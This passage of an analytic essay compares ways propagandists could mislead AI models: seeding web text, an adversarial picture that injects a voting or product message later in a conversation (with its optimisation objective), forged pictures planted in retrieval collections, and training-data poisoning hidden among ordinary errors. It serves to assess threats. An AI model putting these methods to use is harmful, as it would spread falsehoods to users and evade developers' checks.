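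But The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* explains that NewsGuard worded each of 19 false claims in three ways. One version asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true, and one imitated a person with bad intentions. The 32% figure therefore combines answers a curious user might see with answers a propagandist could get by asking for them. If the neutral questions produced fewer false answers, as seems likely, the figure overstates the risk to a user who asks neutrally.

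NewsGuard's use of leading questions is defensible because they are part of ordinary use: someone who has just watched a fake video may well ask a question that assumes it is real. One result from its 2024 audit is also hard to explain by missing coverage alone. Several chatbots repeated a story about the murder of an Egyptian journalist who had supposedly revealed that the Ukrainian president's family owned a villa in Egypt. The chatbots cited a site that *The New York Times*, *Wired* and others had already linked to a Russian disinformation operation.

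A sceptic could plausibly answer that an article exposing a website might not appear when someone searches for an invented journalist's name, so the false story might still have been the best match for that search. But an operator could also create such a data void on purpose, by inventing a person or event that nobody else has written about, so the two explanations are compatible.

On the available evidence, some operators write for chatbots, and data voids explain much of their success. Neither finding gives operators a strong reason to start poisoning images. Text on the web can affect several assistants the day it is published, and the operator doesn't need to know anything about their encoders.

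Seeded text might also enter the training data later, although the filters in Graf and colleagues' test rejected most pages. The Columbia Journalism Review column therefore goes too far in warning that whatever a chatbot takes in eventually becomes part of the model, where its source disappears. But some of the text may still pass such filters, and an operator who has already published it needs to do nothing more.

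### Altering a picture instead of the training data

Operators can also mislead an assistant about pictures without influencing its training, for example by altering a picture that people are likely to upload. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) made an altered photograph influence answers long after the user had stopped asking about it.

The attack works because an assistant usually keeps an uploaded picture in its input for the rest of the conversation. A user might find a striking photograph of a landmark online and ask where it is. The assistant answers correctly, and the conversation moves on to other subjects. When the user later asks which party to vote for, the altered picture makes the assistant recommend the attacker's choice. The published objective combines the two behaviors:

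maximize log p(y₁ | t₁, x̃) + log p(y₂ | c, t₂, x̃) over x̃, subject to ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, x̃ is the altered one, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. The first term makes the normal answer y₁ likely when the user asks the harmless question t₁. The second term makes the attacker's message y₂ likely when the user asks the chosen question t₂ after a conversation c. Schlarmann and Hein varied the length of c during the search so that the picture would work both early and late in a conversation.

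The tests covered three open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, and used messages about voting, stocks, phones and cars. An attack counted as successful only if the message appeared after the chosen question and nowhere earlier. The attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated exchanges, although the search had used conversations of at most eight turns. One message recommended an "Apple iCar", which does not exist, so the attacker was not limited to products the model already knew.

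An altered picture works as soon as someone uploads it, so an operator doesn't have to wait for a new model. But Schlarmann and Hein needed the model's weights to prepare the picture. They found that it also worked on retrained versions of the same model, but getting it to work on an unrelated private model is much harder. The user also has to upload that picture and later raise the right subject in the same conversation. If 10,000 people uploaded it and 1% of them later asked about voting, at most 100 would see the message.

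An attacker who visibly alters a picture doesn't need the model's weights. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one detail of a picture and put the altered picture in a collection that an AI system searched before answering. For example, to make a system give the wrong number of toes for a rooster, an attacker would edit only the feet. The system finds the picture because it still shows a rooster, then treats the false detail as evidence.

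Many such systems find pictures by searching captions that another model has written. Liang and colleagues explain why this step tends to miss the forgery. A caption describes the whole scene, such as a rooster in a yard, and rarely mentions details like the number of toes. Only the user's question directs the model to the altered part, so a safety check on the caption does not detect the alteration.

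In collections of 30,000 pictures, the full attack succeeded between 40% and 65% of the time, depending on the setup. The six models that wrote the answers included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had no internal access to the systems they attacked. Even when a model could answer correctly without a picture, the forged picture changed its answer to the attacker's more than 60% of the time on average.

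These rates would probably be lower on the open web. The collections consisted of everyday photographs, so they contained few other roosters that could outrank the forged one, and the system passed only the best match to the model that answered. A real search might also return several genuine pictures. The web also contains vastly more pictures than these collections, and the search found the forged picture less often in a larger collection. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found the picture 92.8% of the time among 1,000 photographs and 79.8% of the time among 30,000.

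Still, a hidden pattern that changes one encoder's numbers may do little to another's, as the low transfer rates for the Trump task show. By contrast, a rooster with the wrong number of toes is the same visible error for every model, and a person who looks closely can see it too. The Talarico video had the same advantage, because it could mislead people directly while AI tools repeated its claim.

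### How ordinary mistakes help and compete with an attack

Unpoisoned assistants also misidentify what is in images. In an earlier test, one such model gave a wrong name for 65 of 84 celebrity photographs. Errors like these would make it hard for a developer to notice an attack.

Suppose that one in 10,000 recurring false answers comes from poisoning and the rest are ordinary mistakes. A developer then notices that an assistant gives the same wrong name for nearly every photograph of one person. If this pattern is 50 times more common in poisoned cases than in ordinary ones, the odds of poisoning rise to about 1 in 200. The developer would still be right to suspect an ordinary mistake first, and might correct the answer without ever looking for altered samples in the training data. Confirming an attack would require finding those samples.

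If the developer found the altered pictures, the operator would lose much of this cover. The operator could not pass them off as a mistake, as one could with a wrong article, because nobody accidentally alters dozens of pictures of one man so that an encoder represents them as another. A developer who recorded each picture's source might also be able to trace the contributor.

The same mistakes reduce the need for an attack. An operator can show an assistant many news photographs, wait for a useful error and publish a screenshot. If the assistant misidentified someone in 2% of the photographs, 500 attempts would yield about ten errors to choose from. The screenshot carries the assistant's authority, and the operator hasn't tampered with anything. It may also be genuine evidence that the assistant is unreliable, which suits an operation that aims to spread general distrust.

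However, the operator cannot choose the content of such an error, and other users may not get the same answer. Poisoning is useful when the operator needs an assistant to repeat a particular falsehood to people who have never seen the operator's posts.

### Which operators might choose it

Poisoning would be a poor choice for an operation like Storm-1516. Such an operation wants to damage a particular candidate in the weeks before a vote, with a story it can invent at short notice, and it seems willing to be caught. A fake video meets those needs.

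The objections to poisoning are much weaker if the operator is part of the training data supply chain. A firm that sells annotated pictures to a developer knows that the developer will seriously consider its samples. It may also know which model the developer will tune and when, and it has an ordinary reason to submit thousands of captioned pictures. A government with influence over a developer would be even better placed, although it could then ask the developer for the answers it wanted without hiding anything in pictures.

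The most plausible user of this method is therefore a patient operator with access to one developer's data and a falsehood that will still be useful in a year. The operator would probably target a type of picture that people ask assistants about, which makes very famous people such as presidents poor targets because few users need help recognizing them. The table compares this option with the two main alternatives. Web seeding includes fake videos, articles and forged pictures that an assistant finds by searching.

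| | Web seeding | Manipulated picture at the time of use | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for a crude video; a government paid nearly $1 million to the firm behind the fake think tank | Computing for each picture, and a copy of the model or a close relative | Little computing, but access to training data and knowledge of the model |
| Delay | Less than a day in the Talarico case | None once a user uploads the picture | Probably months, until the developer releases the tuned model |
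| Reach | People who ask about the subject, on any assistant that finds the material | People who upload that picture and ask about the chosen topic | Anyone who asks the poisoned model about the chosen kind of picture |
| Duration | Often short, if reliable coverage appears | The rest of the conversation, and again with each new upload | Until the developer blocks the answer or retrains or replaces the model |
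| Evidence of use | Real operations, including the Talarico video; experiments by Liang and colleagues for forged pictures | Experiments on open models by Schlarmann and Hein | Experiments on open models by Xu and colleagues and by Jian and Yang |
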